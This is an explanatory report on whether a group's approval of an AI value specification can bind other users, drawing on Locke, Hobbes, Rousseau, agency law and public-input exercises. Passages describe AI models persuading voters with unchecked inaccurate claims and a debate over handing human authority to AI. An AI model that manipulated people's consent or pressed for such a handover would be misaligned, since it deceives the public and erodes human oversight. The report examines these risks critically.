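# Consent theory and whether some people's approval of AI values can bind others

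## What consent does and what it means to approve an AI system's values

Consent theory is the part of moral and political philosophy that studies when a person's agreement changes what others may do to her or what she owes them. Its best-known political use dates from the seventeenth century, when Thomas Hobbes and John Locke traced the duty to obey the law to the consent of the governed. A newer use concerns artificial intelligence. Companies that build widely used AI systems now write down the values and rules they train those systems to follow, in what this report calls a value specification. Anthropic publishes one for its model Claude and calls it a constitution. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Microsoft published a third in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A developer could also ask a defined group of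 people to approve its draft, a step known as ratification. Whether ratification is consent, and whose consent it could be, are questions for consent theory.

Suppose a developer drafts a value specification and puts it to 1,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 800 vote to approve it and 200 vote against. The developer trains its system on the text and deploys the system to a billion users, so that there is one approver for every 1.25 million users. Five people stand in different relations to this vote:

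- The approver voted yes.
- The outvoted voter voted no.
- The unasked user talks to the system daily and has never heard of the vote.
- The non-user has never opened it, but her insurer uses it to assess claims, and it has turned hers down.
- The person born later will grow up among schools and employers that rely on the system, long after the vote closed.

For each person, we can ask whether the 800 approvals permit the developer to do something to her that would have been wrong before, and whether they give her any new obligations. The approver at least did something that might have had these effects. The other four withheld their approval or never had the chance to give it, so we need an argument for why the agreement of 800 people should change what the developer may do to them or what they owe.

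### How developers write a value specification and train a model on it

So far the companies do most of the drafting themselves. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and staff from several functions approve the final text. The Spec separates hard rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. By the company's account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. The public can comment, and Constantin notes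 that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic took feedback on the constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and treats it as the "final authority" with which all other training and instructions should agree. Both companies have also asked the public for input, but neither describes a public vote that decides whether its document takes effect.

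A text affects a model only after developers turn it into training data. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, show the steps on a small scale. They used a constitution of ten short principles and 2,000 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. A language model answered each prompt, criticised its answer against one randomly selected principle and revised it. The researchers trained a second model on the revised answers. That model then wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and a third model picked the one that better fitted a randomly selected principle. A final round of training on these choices made the favoured kind of answer more likely. Anthropic uses a related method. Claude uses Anthropic's constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions on both.

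A trained model follows its written values only in part. Bell and colleagues tested a model trained on a constitution that included a principle against giving anyone false or harmful information. They still found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its answers to 100 hostile prompts, compared with 37 percent for a model whose constitution had no such principle. OpenAI says its own models can depart from the Spec because training can lag behind changes to the Spec and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in other situations.

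A propose-and-ratify design adds a step before or after deployment. Someone drafts a complete document, perhaps with an AI system doing much of the writing, and a defined group then accepts or rejects it. Bell and colleagues provide a current example of the drafting stage. They start with the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and with statements people wrote about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites this material as general principles, software groups the similar ones, the model summarises each group, and a scoring rule selects five principles from each of the two sources. Because the contributors never see the principles being scored, Bell and colleagues warn that the scores are not a valid expression of support. They describe the output as candidate principles that the people concerned still have to discuss and ratify, and they leave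 the design of a fair ratification process to future work.

### Consent as a power

A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without her agreement wrongs her, even if she badly needs the operation. If she agrees, the same operation is permissible, although its risks and medical benefits have not changed. By communicating her agreement, the patient changes what the surgeon may do. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power.

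In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) explains this power by the value of autonomy, or shaping one's own life. If a person's agreement made no difference to what others could rightly do with her body or property, she would have little control over either. Enoch splits autonomy into nonalienation and sovereignty. A person has nonalienation when what happens to her accords with her deep commitments, and sovereignty when she has the last word. The two usually go together, but a policy can fit someone's commitments perfectly and still infringe her sovereignty if the state enforces it without her actual consent.

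The distinction matters for a user who was never asked. If the drafters researched people like her so carefully that every line of the specification matches her values, she has no complaint of alienation. But she still had no say in the specification, however good the research was.

The surgical patient's permission is limited in scope, so agreeing to the removal of her appendix does not cover the removal of her gallbladder. Her permission makes the operation permissible but does not settle whether it will or should take place. It also applies only to her own body, so if 800 of a hospital's 1,000 patients sign the form, the surgeons may operate only on those 800.

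Permission also differs from a promise, which creates a duty in the person who makes it. A patient who consents to surgery on Monday may withdraw her permission on Thursday without breaking her word. Enoch treats promising as a separate power and explains it by the advantages of a world in which people can bind themselves. Political philosophers often use "consent" for both, since a citizen who consents to a government supposedly permits it to enforce its laws and also promises to obey them.

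### When an act of consent is valid

Saying "I agree" does not always give valid consent. On the standard account, the person must be competent to decide, have adequate information, be free from coercion and deception, and give some sign of consent that others can recognize. Enoch gives the example of a victim who hands a wallet to a threatening robber. The robber gains no right to the wallet, even if the victim hands it over eagerly. Submission to a conqueror is a similar case in political theory. Hobbes thought it counted as consent to the conqueror's rule, but few philosophers now agree.

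If the 1,000 voters are ordinary adults, their competence raises little difficulty, but whether they are adequately informed raises more. Claude's constitution is 84 pages long, and Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, point out that it gives little context on how the text enters training. They also observe that it consists largely of broad standards, which tend to move power from those who write a norm to those who apply it. A voter who approves the standard "broadly ethical" has therefore left most of the decisions to the model that will apply it and the company that trains the model. Her consent can still be valid. Patients do not understand surgery in detail either, and doctors owe them an account of the main risks and alternatives. But a voter who takes the text for a description of how the system will behave has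 misunderstood what she is being asked to approve.

Although nobody threatens the voters, it is hard to judge whether their consent is free from coercion. Enoch stresses that people usually consent from a restricted set of options, and that the force of their consent depends on how those options came about. A patient with only one available treatment can still validly agree to it, since the surgeon did not cause the lack of alternatives. In the running case, however, the developer decided what the voters could choose. The vote had some of the force of a real choice if rejection would have sent the drafters back to work, but it made no difference to deployment if the developer would have deployed the same draft anyway.

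Most ballots would not meet the last condition, a readable sign. A surgical consent form states what the signature permits, but a ballot that reads "Do you approve of this document?" doesn't make clear what a voter does by ticking the box.

### Four things a yes vote can mean

A yes vote might be evidence of what people prefer. Bell and colleagues showed 51 people two constitutions, one made by their own method and one by an earlier method. Forty-one people personally preferred the new one, and 40 preferred it for governing AI behaviour across the US population, about the same share as in the running case. Such figures need care even as evidence. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, neither set came out significantly ahead on either question, so a majority may prefer one package even when people are nearly indifferent between its principles and those of its rival.

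Evidence has two properties that consent lacks. First, better evidence can replace it. A developer that could predict everyone's answers without error would learn nothing from holding the vote, whereas a surgeon who is certain that a patient would sign must still ask her. Second, evidence from a sample can support conclusions about a population. If 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen people approve, the share who would approve in the population they were drawn from is probably within about two and a half percentage points of 80 percent. The vote is therefore evidence about a user who wasn't asked, if the developer drew its sample from people like her. Bell and colleagues have this kind of check in mind when they advise developers to verify that a constitution accurately reflects the values of the population.

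Or the voter may be endorsing the content, meaning that she judges it good, or good enough. People endorse rules that will never apply to them, as a Norwegian might endorse Portugal's constitution. Similarly, the voter might think the specification is excellent for schools but want nothing to do with the system herself. Her endorsement gives others a reason to take the specification seriously, especially if she is well informed, but it doesn't give the developer permission.

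A third possibility is that she permits the developer to treat her in a certain way. She might agree to let the system use her past conversations to interpret her requests, or to let its assessment settle her insurance claim. Her permission makes a difference only if the treatment would wrong her without it, and much of what an AI system does would wrong nobody even without it.

Finally, the vote might be a promise to comply. The voter might promise not to trick the system into breaking its rules, or to accept its decisions when they go against her. The ballot would have to make this explicit, because few people would guess that ticking a box about a company's document committed them to future conduct.

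When political philosophers discuss consent, they mean permission or promise, and the 800 votes affect the fewest people when read in either of those ways. As evidence, the approvals bear on most of the billion users, but as permissions or promises they change something only for the 800 people who gave them, and for each of those only if the conditions of validity hold. The outvoted voter was asked for the same permission and refused it.

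### Authority, legitimacy, obligation and coercion

Calling a specification "binding on everyone" can mean several things. Coercion is the use of force or threats to make people comply. Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce rules for others. Authority is the stronger right to give directives that others have a duty to follow. Political obligation is the duty that corresponds to the state's authority, a citizen's moral duty to obey the laws of her own state because they are its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that this duty is usually thought to be content-independent, meaning that the fact that the law requires an act gives the citizen a reason to do it, whatever she thinks of the act's merits. By contrast, the duty to refrain from murder because murder is wrong would exist without any law.

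A state or army can be justified in using force, or entitled to non-interference, without being owed obedience. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority*, an army that occupies a territory after a just war may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they have no duty to obey it and may be justified in trying to escape. Other states normally owe a legitimate state non-interference but not obedience. Philosophical anarchists go further and hold that most people have no general duty to obey even a decent state, but they do not conclude that anyone should abolish it.

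Legal scholars who write about AI constitutions have concentrated on legitimacy, especially on who may set the values. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from transparency, since a company can publish its reasons at length and still lack any democratic authority to choose the principles. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law is legitimate because a political community is its author, and that AI constitutions without public authorship "read as ceremony". Mei and Broyde's *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) comes closest to consent theory by claiming that those subject to authority must confer it. The last two arguments have different implications for an outvoted voter. She can belong to a community that authors a rule over her objection, but it is hard to see how she conferred an authority she voted to withhold.

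How much of consent theory applies to an AI system's values depends on what the system does. Suppose a user who was never asked to approve those values wants help with a satirical poem about her employer, and the system declines. It has not coerced her or placed her under any duty, and she can write the poem herself. A human ghostwriter could also decline without anyone's prior consent. The case is different if the system is her only practical route to something she has a right to, such as a form that a public office issues only through it. Scale also matters, because a single rule about what to refuse affects a billion people at once, and one can doubt a company's right to that much influence even if no single refusal wrongs anyone.

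Deciding a claim is more serious, because the insurer acts on the system's assessment whether or not the non-user accepts it, and she goes without the money. She can fairly ask what right the insurer had to settle her case by these values. Her contract may give the insurer some discretion over how it assesses claims. If so, she consented to that discretion herself, and the approval of 800 strangers gives the insurer no further permission. If a government agency decided her entitlement to benefits in the same way, the state's coercive power would back the decision, raising the question of political obligation as well as legitimacy.

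An AI system's instructions mostly carry no authority, though they look more like authority than anything else the system does. When the system tells a user to see a doctor today, it resembles an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority calls this theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something but leaves them free to ignore the advice. A warehouse worker whose employer lets the system assign shifts may well have a duty to turn up, but that duty comes from the employment contract and the authority belongs to the employer. The system's instructions would bind by themselves only if people had a duty to follow them because the system issued them. A vote to approve the system's values would create that duty, at most, for voters who had knowingly promised to obey.

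## Express consent and what people have actually approved

Of the five people in the running case, only the approver has done anything that looks like consent. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) gives the best-known account of what such an act can do. Locke holds that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. He then has to explain which acts count as consent and how far each commits a person.

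### Locke on joining a political society

For Locke, express consent is an actual agreement to join a political society. A person gives it by "positive engagement, and express promise and compact", and it makes her a full member. Someone who only lives in the country, owns land there or travels on its roads gives tacit consent, which obliges her to obey the laws only while she stays. Locke writes that people in an established country consent one at a time as they come of age, so others overlook their consent and conclude that people are subjects by birth.

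Locke says that a person who has expressly consented is "perpetually and indispensably obliged" to remain a subject. She is released only if the government collapses or a public act ends her membership. His reason is that a government has direct jurisdiction only over land, and reaches a mere resident through the land she occupies. If she sells the land and leaves, that connection ends. A member has placed herself and everything she owns or will acquire under the government, so she remains bound even if she moves away. This fits how promises work, since the person who makes a promise can't cancel it alone, but it doesn't explain why this promise has to last for life. Employees and tenants bind themselves for fixed terms, and Locke gives no reason here why membership couldn't work the same way.

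Another difference is that Locke's member, by joining, accepts a government that will keep making laws she has not seen, whereas the approver voted on a specific text. If the developer changes that text, the approval does not carry over to the new version. For example, approval of the Model Spec in September 2026 would not have carried over when OpenAI reorganised it in October. A developer could avoid the problem by asking voters to approve its power to write and revise specifications, but that is a much bigger request, and a voter who likes the current draft may well refuse it.

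According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even critics of consent theory typically accept that consent can create obligations, but they object that too few people have given it. An immigrant who swears an oath of citizenship expressly consents by making a promise, but most citizens acquire their citizenship at birth and nobody ever asks them to promise anything. Philosophers such as A. John Simmons and Joseph Raz therefore conclude that only the relatively few people who have explicitly committed themselves have anything like a general duty to obey the law.

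Harry Beran, a political philosopher, accepted that only express consent is binding and proposed in 1987 that states should start asking for it. People who refused could leave, form a new state with others who agreed with them, or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. George Klosko and John Horton doubt that these options would make the consent truly voluntary, since a person who must consent or lose her home is not choosing very freely.

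An AI developer could run a version of Beran's procedure much more easily by showing each user the main points of its value specification when she opens an account and asking her to accept or decline. A user who declines loses a product rather than a country, and she loses little if a rival product is about as good. Users already click to accept terms of service, and a click is an express sign of consent, but only to what the terms set out. A user who has never heard of the specification has not agreed to it by clicking. The procedure works badly for a user whose employer requires the system, because she might lose her job if she refuses. It doesn't reach the non-user, since the account that matters to her belongs to her insurer.

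### What participants approved in two public exercises

AI companies have run two exercises, with about 1,000 people each, that superficially resemble the vote in the running case. In the later one, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI had selected the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself.

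A separate AI model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same four responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This 80 percent is a rate of agreement between rankings, so it does not measure the share of participants who approved of anything. Suppose we count agreement over pairs of responses. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, so a participant who ranks the responses to ten prompts makes 60 comparisons. If every participant matched the ranker on 48 of 60 comparisons, the average would be 80 percent even though nobody agreed with it on all of them. It would also be 80 percent if 800 participants matched the ranker on every comparison and 200 matched it on none.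 Someone who ranked the responses at random would match it on about half.

None of these patterns shows how many people would have approved the Spec. A participant may prefer the answer that the Spec favours and still object to the Spec's wording, or to one company writing the rules for everybody. Some of the agreement may also come from the ranker's earlier training rather than from the text of the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, and thinks this likely influenced how it interpreted expected behaviour.

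After the survey, researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed these against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the concern that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". The participants therefore approved neither the original text nor the changes, and had no power to block either. This is not a flaw in a study of preferences, and OpenAI presents it as public input, but a developer would be wrong to cite such a study as the public's consent, because nobody had given it.

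In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an earlier experiment in which participants helped to write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. The researchers explained in the instructions that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

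The researchers then turned the votes into a constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not satisfy, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other would score only 0.38, so one group's support was not enough if the other group opposed the statement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The cut-off was about 0.72, the score of a statement with about 85 percent support in each group.

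Even if most people support each idea, few may support all of them. If 90 percent of people agreed with each of the 95 ideas, and their opinions on different ideas were unrelated, only about one person in 22,000 would agree with every idea. Real opinions are related, so the true share would be larger, but most people would probably still object to something. They might accept the constitution anyway, as people sign contracts that contain clauses they dislike. The only way to find out is to ask them about the whole document. Huang and colleagues' method does not include this step, but a ratification vote would add it.

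The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The first showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well in language and mathematics. But the public constitution did not replace the company's, and Anthropic itself wrote the text it uses today.

### Approval that the drafter has helped to produce

A developer could show 1,000 people a complete draft and ask each to vote yes or no. If an AI system had written the draft, the developer might also let that system explain it and answer the voters' questions. The voters would then be discussing the draft with a system that may be more persuasive than anyone they have met.

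Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

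The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

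Such an effect could change a ratification vote considerably. If 615 of the 1,000 voters would have approved the draft after reading it alone, and an AI system won over 48 percent of the other 385 without losing any of the original supporters, the total would rise to 800. This example is only illustrative, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not test value specifications, and people who sign up for paid online conversations may be easier to persuade than voters who care about the outcome. But 800 approvals after such conversations could come from a public that had been much more divided.

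The AI models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This raises a difficulty for Locke's view that express consent lasts for life, since a voter could be permanently bound by an opinion that had mostly faded within a year. A developer could check whether its approvals were stable by repeating the vote some months later, without any further persuasion in between.

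Successful persuasion does not by itself invalidate consent. If a surgeon persuades a reluctant patient to have an operation by explaining what will happen without it, the patient's consent is better informed than her refusal was. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that AI persuasion could also leave people better informed, because its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

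Much of the effect did not depend on whether the claims were true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were largely unable to tell the difference, and the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A voter who approves a specification because of a false claim about it lacks the information that valid consent requires, and probably won't notice, much like a patient whose surgeon misstated the risks.

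True but one-sided claims are a harder case. Both sides in a referendum select their facts, and this is ordinary argument because voters can hear each side answer the other. A drafter explaining its own draft has no opponent unless the organisers provide one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies building persuasive AI could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer would have this advantage if its system argued for the draft at length but declined to argue against it. The organisers could reduce the imbalance by having an equally capable system argue against the draft and telling voters who built each system.

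An AI system could also shape what people want long before any vote. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to the options they have, as when the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are less than fully autonomous when injustice has helped to cause them. John Stuart Mill ruled out state intervention against Mormon polygamy on the ground that the women took part voluntarily, and Enoch criticises him for not asking what had shaped their will. Enoch's political conclusions are very tentative, partly because overriding a person's stated choice denies her the final say.

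Enoch does not discuss AI, but his argument applies to a voter who likes a system's values mainly because she has used it for years. Getting used to a product involves no injustice, so her approval still counts. We'd have more reason to doubt it if the developer had illegally driven out its competitors and then asked for approval from customers who had no alternative. We should also be wary of approval from voters who expect the developer to deploy the draft however they vote, since they may have talked themselves into liking it.

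### What nobody can consent to

Even a unanimous vote after a balanced debate would have limits, because some rights are inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up even voluntarily. The usual example is the right not to be a slave. Most theorists hold that a person who agrees to be another's slave takes on no obligation to obey, even if the agreement expresses her will.

Locke argues that people cannot hand over a power they do not have. In his view, nobody has the right to destroy her own life at will, so nobody can give a master that right over her. Many people now reject this premise, but Locke also distinguishes servants from slaves in a way that does not depend on it. A person who sells herself into hard labour is a servant, not a slave, if she and her master agree on limits to the master's power and her obedience.

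Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), argues that an agreement to become a slave contradicts itself. A contract gives each side some claim on the other, but if the master may take everything from the slave, she has no claim that he must honour, so they have not made a contract. Rousseau adds that a person who gives up all freedom of will removes all morality from her acts. He also applies the argument to whole peoples, writing that a people that gave itself to a king for nothing would have to be mad, and that "madness creates no right".

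Under Rousseau's own social contract, each member also gives up all her rights to the community. But she belongs to the community that receives them, and she gains the same rights over every other member as they gain over her. Such a community can make and change its laws, but Rousseau denies that it can submit to another sovereign, because doing so would destroy the agreement that created it.

These arguments don't affect most of a value specification. A rule about when an AI system should refuse a request, for example, gives the system only limited power. But on Rousseau's argument, a provision that the system would govern its users permanently, and that nobody could ever amend its values, would be void even if all billion users had voted for it.

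### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) described a view common among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars, which people would have good reason to prefer once evidence showed they were safer than human drivers.

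Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Critics replied that giving up such decisions could gradually lead to the loss of all human agency. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" earlier that month.

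On the day the report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

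Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. Amodei had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address the remarks that had prompted the dispute. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover.

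Whatever Amodei's own view, his distinction between governing and completing a task is close to Locke's distinction between a slave and a servant. A passenger who lets a car drive itself gives up control for one journey and can end the arrangement when she likes. She gives up no inalienable right, and if the car is the safer driver, she has a good reason to agree. A society under an AI system with unlimited and permanent power would be in the position of Locke's slave. Many arrangements fall between these cases. For example, a legislature might pass a law, repealable at any time, that lets an AI system divide up a health budget. People could consent to this power because it is limited and revocable, but their actual consent would still be needed.

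The argument from better results gives people a reason to agree to a handover, but it does not supply that consent. Even a surgeon with the best record in the country has to ask her patients. Nor can we infer consent from the belief that a handover is coming anyway, because people can expect an outcome, and even prepare for it, without giving anyone permission to bring it about. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's head of strategic futures wrote in a personal capacity, grew out of a lecture about this belief. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball explains that people in the industry expect AI to displace humans as the driving force of society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

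Amodei's distinction is hardest to apply when people hand over one task at a time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Each task they handed over might have been limited and easy to take back at first. But once nobody remembered how to do the work, people could not take it back in practice, even if they still had the right to. A society could then come close to the kind of subjection that Locke and Rousseau thought nobody could consent to, even though every permission had been valid and nobody had voted for the result.

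## Whether a representative, a sample or a majority can consent for others

A developer who claims that outvoted voters or users who were never asked have agreed to an AI's values would have to show that other people's consent counts as theirs. A lawyer can settle a claim for her client because the client hired her, and a parent can sign the form for a child's operation because the child is too young to decide. A tennis club can raise its fees even if some members vote against it, because they joined a club whose rules let a majority set the fees. A vote by 1,000 people on behalf of a billion users would need a comparable justification.

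### Hobbes on authors and actors

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes takes his account of representation from the theatre. He calls anyone who speaks or acts in another person's name an actor, and he calls the person who owns those words and deeds the author. He defines authority as the right to do an act, and an actor has it when the person who holds that right has commissioned him.

If the actor makes an agreement within his commission, the author must keep it as though she had made it herself. She owes nothing under an agreement outside the commission, because no one has to keep an agreement "whereof he is not author". If the actor only pretended to have a commission, the agreement binds him alone. Hobbes adds that anyone who deals with a representative without knowing his authority does so at his own peril. The developer in the running case picked the 1,000 voters itself and knows that no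 user appointed them, so it can't even claim ignorance.

Hobbes then applies the idea to groups. A crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for all of it, and this requires the consent "of every one of that multitude in particular". The representative may be an assembly, in which case he argues that the larger number speaks for the whole assembly, because votes for and against cancel out and the surplus on one side is the only voice left. So the majority decides only within a body that everyone it represents has already authorised. We can tell from the count of 800 to 200 what the 1,000 voters decided, but not whether they were deciding for anybody else.

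Users could authorise representatives if asked. Suppose the developer asked each of its billion users to appoint one of 1,000 delegates. If a user's delegate voted no but the assembly voted yes, the decision would count as hers only if she had authorised the whole assembly and not just her delegate. Either way, the developer would have to consult all billion users, which the vote of 1,000 was supposed to make unnecessary.

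### Ratification in agency law

In law, ratification is a person's approval of something that someone else has already done in her name. It belongs to agency law, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises for the United States. An agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to another person, the agent, acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. If the agent goes beyond his authority, the principal can ratify what he did. DeMott, in *Ratification*, defines this as the principal's own expression of assent to an earlier unauthorised act, which then binds her as if the agent had had authority all along.

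Say an assistant orders 20 desks in his employer's name without permission. If the employer sees the invoice and decides to keep the desks, she has to pay for them. If a colleague had approved the order instead, the employer would owe nothing. Ratification can authorize an act after the fact, but one person's ratification doesn't bind another.

Ratification also requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. In California, according to the case notes in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, the principal must likewise know all the material facts, whether she ratifies in words or by implication. By this standard, a user who was never asked has ratified nothing, however often she opens the app, because she has never heard of the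 specification or the vote.

Even the approver's vote fits the legal model of ratification badly. The American Law Institute reports a case in which a marketing firm sent an unlawful advertisement by text message, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court applied the rule that a person can ratify an act only if whoever did it was her agent or claimed to be. A developer that writes a specification for its own product acts in its own name, so voters cannot ratify the specification. A company also does not become humanity's agent by declaring that it works for humanity's benefit, because a principal controls her agent and humanity does not control the company.

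But if the developer did claim to have drafted the text on behalf of all its users, each of them could adopt or disown it. The 800 would have adopted it, the 200 would have disowned it, and everyone else would not yet have done either, like the employer before she saw the invoice.

### Guardians and other proxies

Hobbes recognises that guardians may represent children and adults who have lost the use of reason without a commission from them. Such people cannot be authors of a guardian's actions, so his authority has to come from whoever has the right to govern them, which is why Hobbes thinks guardianship requires a state. They can become authors of those actions only after they recover their reason and can judge whether the actions were reasonable.

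Modern medicine also lets people make decisions for patients who never authorised them. A court can appoint a guardian for a patient with advanced dementia, and a surgeon can operate on an unconscious accident victim without asking anybody. A healthcare proxy is different because the patient authorised him while she was well. The guardian and the surgeon are justified because the patient cannot decide and the decision cannot wait. A guardian also owes a duty to this particular patient, and a court can remove him if he neglects it.

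The exception for people who cannot consent does not cover competent adults, because someone can ask them. Asking a billion people may be expensive, but that does not make them incapable of answering, and a hospital with a long waiting list still needs each patient's signature. The unasked user is unusually easy to reach because she talks to the developer's system every day. The non-user would take more work to reach, though her insurer has her address and could contact her. Only the person born later cannot answer, and whether anyone living could act as her guardian is a separate question.

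### Locke on why the majority decides

Majority rule is the usual way of binding people who said no, and Locke argues for it in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He holds that any number of people may agree to form a political community without asking the rest, because those who stay out keep the liberty they had before.

Locke argues that the consent of every member makes a community one body that can act as one. A single body can move only one way, so it must go "whither the greater force carries it", and Locke takes the greater force to be the majority. Anyone who joined has therefore agreed to let the majority decide. If she obeyed only the decisions she liked, she would be as free as she was before joining, and the original agreement would have meant nothing.

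Locke also argues that no community could survive if it needed everyone's consent to each decision. Illness and business keep people away, and those who attend disagree. If each member independently had a 99.9 percent chance of turning up and agreeing, a group of 1,000 would be unanimous about 37 percent of the time, and a group of 5,000 less than 1 percent of the time. Locke concludes that people who unite must be understood to give the majority whatever power their purpose requires, unless they have expressly agreed on a higher threshold.

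Most of this reasoning is about what people have agreed to once they have united. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, objects that people who accept majority rule give up their autonomy. Even if Locke is right, his argument requires a body that people have actually joined. The users of a global AI system have not joined one, since each has an agreement with the developer but not with the other users. They are more like people who rent tennis courts by the hour from the same owner than members of a tennis club. If 80 percent of the renters like a new dress code, the owner may impose it because he owns the courts, but their approval does not mean that the other 20 percent have agreed to it.

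A developer could try to create the missing body by inviting users to join an association whose majority would approve or reject specifications. Users who joined would be in roughly the same position as the members of Locke's political society. But they would have given the association only the power its purpose required, and someone who joined for help with her letters and tax returns has not obviously agreed to let it decide how insurers handle claims. Users who declined to join would remain outside the association, as would non-users.

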